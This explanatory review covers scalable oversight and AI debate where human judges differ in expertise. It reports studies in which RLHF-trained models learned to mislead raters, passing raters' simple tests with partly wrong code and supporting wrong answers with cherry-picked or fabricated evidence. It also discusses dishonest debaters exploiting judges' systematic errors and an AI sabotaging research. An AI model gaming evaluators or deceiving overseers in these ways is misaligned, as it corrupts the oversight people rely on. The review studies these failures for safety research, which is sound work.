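# Scalable oversight when overseers differ widely in expertise

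## What is scalable oversight, and what does it mean for overseers to differ in expertise?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for methods to help overseers check AI outputs they could not reliably check unaided. An overseer may be a person or a weaker AI model that its developers trust. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, separate two uses for such methods. In training, the method should make honesty the model's best policy, and at the time of use, it should catch false or harmful outputs. Researchers usually describe their proposals with a single judge (the person or model that gives the verdict) in mind, but in practice there are many overseers, and their expertise varies widely.

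Suppose a student asks an AI what mainly forms when 2-bromo-2-methylbutane reacts with potassium tert-butoxide, a strong and bulky base. The AI names 2-methyl-2-butene and cites Zaitsev's rule, a textbook rule for predicting the product of such reactions. The rule is real, but the answer is wrong because a base this bulky pulls off the hydrogen atom that is easiest to reach, which mainly produces 2-methyl-1-butene. Three people must each approve or reject the answer. An organic chemist sees the error and rejects the answer. A doctor, who took organic chemistry years ago, half remembers Zaitsev's rule and approves. A lay rater recognises none of the names, can judge only how well the answer is written, and approves it on that basis.

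The chemist here is a domain expert, trained in the exact task. The doctor is a near-expert, trained in an adjacent field, and the lay rater is a novice. The doctor and the lay rater made the same mistake for different reasons, so assistance that helps one may not help the other.

### Why the verdict matters

Developers train AI models on verdicts like these, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, developers train a second model to imitate the ratings, and the AI then learns to produce whatever the second model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities. R\* is correctness, which is what developers want. R^human is what a rater approves, often in a hurry. R^train is the automatic imitation of R^human, and it is the only one the AI is trained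 to raise. All three rise together if raters can tell right from wrong, but if they can't, an AI can gain reward by becoming more convincing without becoming more correct.

In the chemistry case, two of the three raters approved the wrong answer, so a majority vote would teach the AI that citing Zaitsev's rule earns approval. *REALM* (2026) notes that when a model is trained to imitate labelled examples, the labels come from crowdworkers of varying expertise, and that most pipelines keep the majority label and discard the record of who gave each label.

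Wen and colleagues tested what this does in practice. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one of the story conditions, the raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The programming task shows most clearly how this can happen. Raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The model learned to write programs that passed the raters' tests but were still partly wrong, and its code became harder to read.

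These raters lacked time more than knowledge, with three minutes for a story question and ten for a program. A lack of knowledge would plausibly have the same effect, though this is an inference. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch. The worst case is a systematic error, one that judges repeat in the same direction. The doctor's error is systematic, so adding ten more doctors with the same half-remembered rule would not help.

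### Four ways to help a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs give opposing answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge then picks a winner. In their example, one AI proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the two AIs thought decisive, not a full comparison of Alaska and Bali, and has to settle only the point where that argument stops. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues prove results for an idealised judge but treat this claim as an empirical matter. In the chemistry case, an opposing AI would bring up the size of the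 base, and the judge would have to decide whether size overrides the rule.

In consultancy, a judge talks with one adviser, and no opponent points out what the adviser leaves out. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, and the researchers assign the adviser to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The judge may question the adviser for as many rounds as seem worthwhile, then gives the probability of each answer. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single rater faces a single source that may be trying to mislead.

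A critique is a list of claimed faults in an output, written by an AI. The judge sees both the output and the list, decides which faults are real, and assesses the output accordingly. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a critique pointing out that a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom when it is set in a video game. The method depends on faults being easier to check than to find. That is true of the video game example for anyone who can read the story. It is less clearly true of the statement "this base is too bulky for Zaitsev's rule", because a lay rater can't check it any better than the original answer.

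When the AI explains its answer, the judge sees the answer with reasons or highlighted evidence for it and decides whether to accept it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, story raters saw the model's argument beside the passage. The weakness is that the same AI produces both the answer and the reasons for it. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers included cherry-picked and fabricated evidence.

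All four protocols are exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, expect the risk to grow when evaluators believe that the system knows more than they do, which is the normal condition in scalable oversight. A novice who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, probably more often than by working alone, but will catch none of the AI's errors. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the judge always believes the AI. It would score very well on accuracy with today's fairly truthful models but provide no oversight at all. Judge accuracy therefore means little unless we also know how often the AI was wrong and what the judge did in those cases.

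### Sandwiching

Scalable oversight is hard to test because if nobody can check the AI's answer, nobody can tell whether the judge got it right. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using tasks that some people can already do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) took the design from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Recchia and colleagues trace an earlier form of it to work by Irving and Askell in 2019.

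Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than novices and less capable than experts. The novices use the method being tested to try to get reliable work out of the model, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. Once the novices are satisfied, the experts score the result. If it is poor, the researchers revise the method and begin again. Bowman and colleagues borrow an example from Cotra, in which non-clinicians try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or opening the medical literature. The ban on expert help makes the exercise informative because, for a sufficiently capable AI, there will be no experts to ask.

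In Bowman and colleagues' own, looser trial, participants could only chat with the model, and an answer key stood in for the experts. The trial found that the chat helped. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses the design, with non-experts who tell a model in ordinary language what software to build, and compares the results with those of expert supervision.

Sandwiching divides people into those who can do the task and those who cannot, but the doctor in the chemistry case fits neither group.

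### What expertise consists of

The most visible part of expertise is knowing the facts, such as the fact that bulky bases are an exception in this example. Checking reasoning is a separate skill. A good lawyer with no chemistry might still notice that the AI cited a rule without showing that it applied. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes how to build automated graders from panels of specialists, calls domain knowledge "necessary but not sufficient". It describes screening for people who separate evidence from interpretation and notice when an adequate-looking response depends on hidden assumptions. Candidates are given ambiguous cases and graded on how thorough their reasoning is, whether or not their answer matches the assessors' own.

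Calibration is knowing how likely one is to be wrong. Michael and colleagues rewarded it in their experiment by scoring judges on the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Ignoring the deduction for rounds, a judge who is right on 70% of questions averages about −0.88 per question by always claiming 70% confidence, but −1.35 by always claiming 95%, because confident mistakes lower the score so much. A calibrated judge is useful even when ignorant. For example, a doctor who knew that their memory of organic chemistry was unreliable would pass a question about it to a chemist.

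Judges also bring prior beliefs, formed before they see the AI's output. These may concern the subject, like the doctor's rule, or the AI itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent, reasoning that nobody would pay them to evaluate it otherwise. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports an existing belief, then makes that assumption harder to correct.

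Many experiments leave out prior beliefs, and some also leave out subject knowledge. Michael and colleagues created a gap between judge and debaters by asking about fictional stories that only the debaters could read. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. This is a clean way to study how people weigh arguments, but it represents the lay rater much better than the doctor because the judge starts out uninformed rather than mistaken.

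### How researchers measure it

Researchers sort judges by proxies for expertise. Years of practice are easy to record but measure only exposure, and a clinician can practise for decades without often seeing a given disease or learning which past diagnoses were wrong. Training level (student, resident, specialist) reflects what a person studied, which may not be what the task needs. Unassisted accuracy, the share of questions a judge gets right without AI help, is the closest proxy. However, it requires an answer key, and Bowkis and colleagues stress that many important tasks have none because reasonable experts disagree about them. It can also miss the ability to judge someone else's argument, which is what an overseer has to do.

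These measures can disagree in practice. Bowman and colleagues recruited five supposed non-experts for each of two tasks. In each group, one person working without help far outscored the rest, with 84% against 57% on specialised exam questions and 89% against 49% on reading comprehension under a time limit. Both also beat the model. The researchers reasonably left them out of the results, since sandwiching requires non-experts who perform worse than the model. Studies also apply the labels inconsistently. The reading questions came from a collection called QuALITY, and Bowman and colleagues treated adults answering them in five minutes as non-experts. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes with questions from the same collection and called them experts.

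### How far apart people can be

GPQA, a question set that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, shows how wide a gap in expertise can be. Bowman, who helped build it, describes the process in his 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. People with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics wrote the questions, and someone else from the same subfield confirmed that each could be answered. Someone from a different scientific or technical field then tried each question, with web access and tens of minutes, to confirm that it was hard for an outsider. Many questions depend on what Bowman calls tradecraft, practical knowledge that specialists seldom write down, so a search engine is of limited use.

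*GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports that specialists scored 65% and the skilled outsiders 34%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The benchmark's makers wanted questions that outsiders would fail, so the gap is wider than it would be on ordinary chemistry questions. Still, the outsiders were capable and had time and internet access, yet they scored much closer to guessing than to the specialists.

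In 2023 GPT-4 with web search scored 39% on GPQA, about the same as the outsiders. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its main index in September 2026 because models had saturated it, and by October the best model on the firm's page, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 96.3%. Comparing that score with the human scores is rough, because it is for Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, and the human scores are for a wider set. At face value, the specialists score about 31 points below the model and 31 points above the outsiders. GPQA is no longer suitable for a sandwiching experiment, because both experts and novices now score below the AI on these questions.

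Overseers can differ in how well they understand the subject. A debate might quickly lead a chemist to notice the bulky base, but leave a doctor defending Zaitsev's rule and a lay rater siding with whichever AI writes better. A protocol that works for one kind of judge may therefore not work for the others.

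## What do the formal guarantees of debate assume about the judge?

Much of the research on debate consists of theorems about what a limited judge can settle with help from two much stronger debaters. These theorems are a large part of the case that debate could still work when AIs know far more than people. Every proof replaces the human judge with a simplified stand-in. In 2018 the stand-in was an algorithm that never made mistakes, and later versions allow for noise and disagreement. Only a few recent and unfinished proposals cover a judge who would make the same mistake every time, such as a doctor who half remembers Zaitsev's rule.

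### A judge that never errs

Irving and colleagues stated their result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They modeled the judge as an algorithm, H, that reads a statement and returns "true" or "false". H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Theorists usually use this limit to represent a feasible amount of work. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

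Longer debates let this kind of judge settle harder problems. If H answers a question q alone, it can handle P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If one AI may offer a solution x for H to check, H can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. If a second AI may then raise an objection y, the answer is yes when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), that is, when there is some x that H accepts whatever the objection y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can handle PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

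Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers in a huge range. Testing one number is easy, but there are far too many to test. Alice, the AI defending an answer, states the total for the range and the count for its lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two smaller counts must be false, and her opponent Bob points to it. They split that half the same way and continue until one number remains. A range of about a billion numbers takes 30 splits. The judge does some addition and subtraction, then tests one number at the end.

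This judge has very little to check, but the proof requires its verdict on the last number to be correct every time. The theorem also establishes only that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is some polynomial-time judge with which perfectly played debate gives the correct answer. Real overseers' knowledge is not chosen to suit the problem, so the theorem does not show that debate works for any particular overseer.

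The same paper compares debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can let two strong programs finish the game and count the score. A master would count the same score, so the difference in expertise no longer matters by the time the judge is needed. The chemistry debate, by contrast, ends on whether a base is too bulky for Zaitsev's rule to apply, and the chemist and the lay rater differ as much in their ability to judge that as they did at the start. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and leave it to experiments to show whether people can play the part of H.

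### A judge that answers at random

The 2018 model is unrealistic in two ways. An honest debater might need unlimited computing power to win, and the model treats human judgement as an algorithm that someone could write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses both problems. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited resources. Human judgement is represented by an oracle, a black box that answers any question. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, while the rules of the debate require answers from real people. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) explain in the conference version that real people are needed to ensure that humans would agree with the trained model's decisions.

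In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and a person checks that step. The debaters may also question separate copies of each other that cannot see the earlier conversation, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent. The paper's motivating case is an AI that drafts a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A human rater would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was. The judge has to be right about only one step per debate, but Bob chooses that step, so the guarantee requires a judge who would be right about any step he might choose.

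People disagree with each other and with themselves, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove a version in which the oracle is random. Each answer is drawn independently and is "yes" with a probability that depends on the question. In their example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that it has such a flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

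The raters' answers therefore define what counts as correct. Alice wins by predicting how people would judge the study, whether or not it is flawed. Suppose the oracle picks at random among the chemist, the doctor and the lay rater. Two of the three accept the wrong product, so an honest Alice should report a two-thirds chance of acceptance, and the protocol would count that as correct. The theorem guarantees that debate gives the same result as a long process of human checking would, but not that this result is true.

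The number of human answers depends on K, a measure of how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in those answers. If the chance of a "yes" moves by at most one percentage point on every question, the chance of the final conclusion moves by less than K points. To settle a dispute, the judge collects 192d² log 100 answers to the same question, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1, that is about 20 million answers. The proof treats this number as a constant because it does not grow with the length of the task, but it grows with the square of K. The figure is not a practical estimate, since it comes from constants chosen for a proof, and the computer-checked version uses different ones. Even so, a "constant number of human judgements" can be very large when the judges are noisy.

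Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is also fallible in other ways. Their random oracle covers people whose answers vary, but they leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some subset of questions, as in the doctor's case.

### When the judge is right and the wrong side still wins

Some debates go wrong even when the judge makes no mistake. Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it appeared in debate experiments. In this problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts so that one part must be false, but neither debater can find out which.

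For example, suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both AIs can run a fast test showing that it is not prime. Alice divides the range of possible factors into many intervals and claims that none contains a factor. To expose her, Bob must point to an interval that does, but finding one means factoring the number, which no known method can do efficiently. He has to guess, and he will probably guess wrong. The judge, whether expert or novice, then looks where Bob pointed, correctly finds no factor there, and gives the win to Alice.

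Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in a form that people could check, which takes a lot of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement and changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The protocol rewards her when Bob's estimates are inconsistent from one round to the next in the direction she named. In the last round, it compares his estimate with a human answer.

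If Alice splits the false claim about the prime into 100 intervals, one of which contains a factor that nobody can find, Bob can give each interval a 1% chance of being the false one. Alice cannot name an interval where his estimate is far off, so she gains almost nothing. Bob now only has to estimate reasonably how likely the flaw is to be in each interval, and no longer has to locate it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an argument to be stable, which rules out some honest arguments that depend on many delicate steps. They measure stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε. They give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof may have no stable version,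 because one bad step can invalidate it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, which makes debate less useful but does not let false claims through. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability and the main theorem after finding an error in an earlier version.

Each debate needs human judgement only at the end, but the theorem assumes the human's answer is correct. When ρ is 4, the definition of stability allows errors to grow up to fourfold at each level, so a 1% chance of error in each human answer could become a 64% chance of a wrong conclusion three levels up. That is a worst case, and errors would probably grow less in most arguments.

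Rewards also grow from round to round, so the human answer affects the payoff most. With ρ at 4 and three levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/256, while a single human answer can change the payoff by as much as 1. Random human errors would average out over many debates, but a small, consistent bias would not, and it could exceed the margin meant to reward honesty. This last point is an inference from the payoffs, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems that still need work.

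Newer protocols change the debaters' task more than the judge's. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a random oracle still settles the disputed claim. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also models human judgement as an oracle and proves that the protocol catches a wrong answer with probability ρ⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With the same values as before, that probability is 1 in 64. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater but keeps the oracle.

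### How many answers does a debate need?

Human judges have limited time, so how often a debate must consult the judge matters almost as much as whether the judge is right. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must read, from the question or from what the debaters wrote, to decide a debate correctly.

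Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the judge may need to read very few bits of a debate. Suppose a calculation consists of m simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads log₂ m bits for the address and three more for Alice's result and the operation's two inputs. With a million operations, that makes about 23 bits. The main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can efficiently settle, with the number of bits growing only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, they put the number at around 20.

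The judge in this theorem reads every bit correctly and then applies one rule of logic. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider a judge who chooses at random which bits to read and may be wrong up to a third of the time. This judge still needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits, where n is the length of the input, so randomness barely reduces the reading required. But this judge errs only by missing relevant bits and never misunderstands the ones it reads. The paper also assumes unlimited debaters, and it leaves open how the count would change if some queries asked for human value judgements. The theorem therefore shows how little a judge has to read, but not that a lay rater would understand 20 bits about bulky bases.

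### What happens when the judges differ

None of these theorems specifies who provides the oracle's answers. Suppose a developer recruits a pool of people, puts each question to several of them, and takes the majority answer. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

If the votes are independent and each is right with probability 1/2 + d, where d is positive, then by Hoeffding's inequality a majority of k votes is wrong with probability at most exp(−2kd²). The table shows how many votes this bound requires to keep the risk of a wrong majority to at most 1%.

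| Who votes on the question | Chance that a vote is right | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who are right 80% of the time | 80% | 26 |
| Judges who are right 55% of the time | 55% | 922 |
| 40% experts at 80%, 60% novices at 45% | 59% | 285 |
| 40% experts at 60%, 60% novices at 30% | 42% | No number is enough |
| Only the experts from the row above | 60% | 231 |

The bound overstates how many votes are needed. An exact calculation gives 13 for judges who are right 80% of the time and roughly 540 for judges who are right 55% of the time. By either calculation, weak judges are useful as long as they are better than chance, but many of them are needed. If 922 judges were each right 45% of the time, the majority would be wrong at least 99% of the time, and adding more such judges would make a wrong majority even more likely.

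The two mixed pools contain the same experts and novices in the same proportions. On the easier question, the novices are slightly worse than chance, but the experts more than make up for them, and voting works with about 11 times as many votes as it would take with experts alone. On the harder question, the experts are still right more often than not, but the novices' errors outweigh this, and a majority of 285 votes would be wrong at least 97% of the time. Experts would have to make up more than two thirds of the pool for voting to help.

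The number of votes needed also grows with the number of queries in a debate. If humans had to vote on 20 queries, and the developer wanted at most a 1% risk of any mistake among them, the bound would require 43 votes per query from judges who are right 80% of the time, or 860 votes in total. For judges who are right 55% of the time, the total would be more than 30,000.

A wide range of accuracy therefore mostly affects how many votes are needed, provided that the average vote on each question is better than chance. If the average vote on a question is worse than chance, the guarantee fails, and adding votes doesn't help. Accuracy averaged over many questions doesn't show whether there are questions like this. A pool whose majority is right on 95% of questions would be wrong 5% of the time if questions arrived at random. In a debate, though, the AIs influence which question the judge finally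 has to answer. If a dishonest debater can steer the argument towards the other 5%, the pool could be wrong in nearly every debate that matters.

The formula also assumes that votes are independent. If ten doctors rely on the same half-remembered rule, counting their votes as ten separate opinions would make the result look much safer than it is.

### Errors that a debater can look for

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to build such errors into the theory of debate. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. A debate should then be safe if its conclusion does not depend on any small set of human answers.

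His proposal lets Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes. If both AIs have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any such replacement. In the chemistry case, an argument that rested entirely on people's opinion of bulky bases would probably fail, because Bob could overrule that opinion. Alice would do better to add other support, such as measurements from the same reaction.

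The questions Bob might reject are too numerous to list, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob instead. The other participants can ask the copy whether it would reject a given question, and the protocol tests the copy on a random sample of questions to check that it does not reject too many. The copy would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving does not yet know how to avoid that.

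The harder problem is specifying which questions ε is measured over. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might ask almost nothing except those. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions from the one that debaters produce once they have learned to play well, and notes that the two could be very different. Developers can observe the debaters' questions only after training. Most measures of expertise record the error rate in ordinary work, and a low rate there does not show that a judge will be reliable in a debate.

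Readers of the post raised two further difficulties. One imagined replacing people with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will ever stop running. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant to any one program, so Bob could change all of those, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her case without the oracle. The rule may therefore be too strict for narrow questions, which are common in specialist work. Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε without an answer key. A reply suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time, and also raising ε until the protocol starts to block useful work, then lowering it a little. The second method would give developers a workable value, but they would be choosing it for usefulness rather than safety.

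Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) treat the same danger as judge hacking, in which an AI learns to win a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that they show systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes attempts to manipulate AI judges during training. The theorems guarantee that skilled debaters will arrive at the answer the oracle supports, so if the oracle is wrong about something, better debaters will arrive at its error more reliably.

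A better protocol may not be enough to fix this. In a forum comment, Irving describes debate as a faster way to carry out an enormous calculation in which people would consider every branch of every argument. If people are systematically biased, even the full calculation can give a wrong answer. He still thinks some protocols could be made robust to certain kinds of systematic error.

### Choosing better judges

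Sending each question to people who can answer it can help. In the harder of the two mixed pools, dropping the novices turns a vote that was bound to fail into one that needs 231 experts. But someone has to know who the experts are on each question. A doctor may seem a reasonable choice for a question about organic chemistry, but the answer may depend on an exception the doctor has forgotten. Routing also fails if the experts do worse than chance. And if the wording of a question determines who receives it, a debater might learn to word questions so that they reach the wrong people.

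Diverse juries, which Voudouris and colleagues favour, require less knowledge about who is right. Suppose that three professions each hold mistaken beliefs about 10% of questions. If all three are wrong about the same 10%, a jury with one member from each is no better than any of its members. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of the three will be wrong on only 2.8% of questions. If their mistakes never overlap, the majority is always right. The benefit comes from jurors having different blind spots, and people with different job titles may still have learned from the same textbook. Even a 2.8% error rate is only safe if debaters cannot find the questions that the majority gets wrong. A diverse jury leaves fewer of these questions for debaters to find, which adding more jurors of the same kind would not do.

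Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on such measures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to show that:

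- training has made the AI good at debate,
- being good at debate means being right most of the time,
- the AI stays that way once it is in use, and
- the remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster.

The judge matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they ask only for a limit on systematic error. People could not judge every debate, so in practice an AI model would imitate the human judges. The developer would then need one limit on how far the human judges depart from the truth and another on how far the model departs from the human judges. The human verdict could be an average over several judges, in which case the mixed-pool problem would apply here too, and a model that perfectly imitated the harder pool would learn to give wrong verdicts.

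A developer could test human judges by running trial debates in a field such as mathematics and comparing the verdicts with known answers. Buhl and colleagues point out that good results there might not carry over to questions without known answers, where a developer could only look for biases that researchers already know about. Nobody knows how low the systematic error would have to be. Buhl and colleagues also worry about judges who see only the last piece of an argument. A debater could use the same word in two senses in different parts of a debate, and a judge who looked at one part would not notice. This could fool experts as easily as novices, since each part might be sound on its own.

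Some of their remedies directly address expertise. Developers could give judges better tools, find the "right number and type of judges", or let debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong. The sketch also excludes questions that depend on values and is limited to AI research, where the authors expect less systematic bias. They still expect good human input to be among the hardest parts to achieve, and they do not think anyone could make a strong safety argument along these lines today. The sketch specifies what to measure but does not yet include any measurements of judges.

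### When the experts disagree

So far, every question has had a right answer that a good enough expert would give. Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the safety case's four authors, extend to debate their point about tasks that have no answer key. Debate and similar methods divide a hard question into easier ones and assume that a single person can judge each one clearly and correctly. But some of the smaller questions may be just as open to dispute. Their example is how much a particular experiment reveals about whether a new AI is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Experts could read the same experiment carefully and disagree, and a wrong judgement on this one point could invalidate the whole assessment.

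This objection fits the 2018 protocol better than the later ones. Doubly-efficient debate can represent disagreement, because Alice can predict that 60% of experts will find the experiment relevant, and she wins if they do. But even a correct prediction about the panel doesn't establish whether the 60% or the other 40% are right, and a panel from a neighbouring field might split the other way. The choice of judges therefore partly decides the answer to such a question, and more votes won't show which panel was the better choice.

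Bowkis and colleagues add that the smaller judgements are hard to recombine because their errors are related. Suppose ten papers each suggest that an AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If those chances were independent, it would be almost impossible for all ten to mislead. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, there is a 10% chance that all ten mislead. Human reviewers can share assumptions too, as in the problem of the ten doctors.

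They suggest choosing and training judges more carefully, designing interfaces that draw attention to the decisive points, and having experts deliberate in a structured way. They doubt that this will be enough, because human judgement has limits that better procedures cannot remove. They still see value in dividing up hard questions, as long as people judge the parts more accurately than they would judge the whole. We do not yet know how often that is true of the questions that matter most for AI safety.

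## How well does debate work for human judges who lack subject knowledge?

Results from experiments with human judges vary widely, and much of the variation seems to come from what the judges lacked. Judges who lacked only a text that the debaters could quote reached 84% to 88% accuracy with the best debaters. Debate also improved the answers of judges who lacked knowledge of science, but their accuracy was still not far above chance.

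### Debates about a story the judge could skim

The earliest of these experiments used QuALITY, the collection of reading questions about long stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The researchers gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. The workers could open the story, but at about 5,000 words it was too long to read in that time.

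Each worker answered some questions with only the story, some with the story and the excerpts, and some with the arguments as well. Workers were most accurate with the story and the excerpts, and adding the arguments did not help. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of them said they mistrusted the arguments, though these workers did no better or worse than the rest.

The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired new writers to rebut the original arguments. They also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, a difference that could be due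 to chance. When the researchers changed the scoring so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the error rates were almost the same (13.3% and 13.7%).

These judges could look for the answer themselves, using the excerpts as a guide, so the arguments may have added little. Parrish and colleagues left open whether debate would help more with highly technical questions, which a judge cannot settle by skimming.

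### Hiding the story

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judges could not open the story and saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted from it. The software highlighted the quotations so that judges knew the wording was genuine. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and most of the others belonged to the research team.

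Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that someone who had read the story would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous. The judges came fairly close to this after seeing an average of 3.5% of the story. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

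An opponent was most useful when the other side was hiding evidence. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Mistakes in debates had other causes, sometimes more than one. In 46% of them the honest debater used the evidence poorly, in 38% the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could reply. More practice or a minimum number of rounds could probably prevent some of these mistakes.

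Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already used. It was also bad at deceiving judges, and debate adds little when judges can already spot a lie. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges chose the right answer 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong one, but only 74% of the time if it argued for the right one.

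*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive. The researchers hired 30 human judges and kept 21 after a trial period, selecting them for how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges were right 78% of the time with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

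The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the other questions elsewhere.

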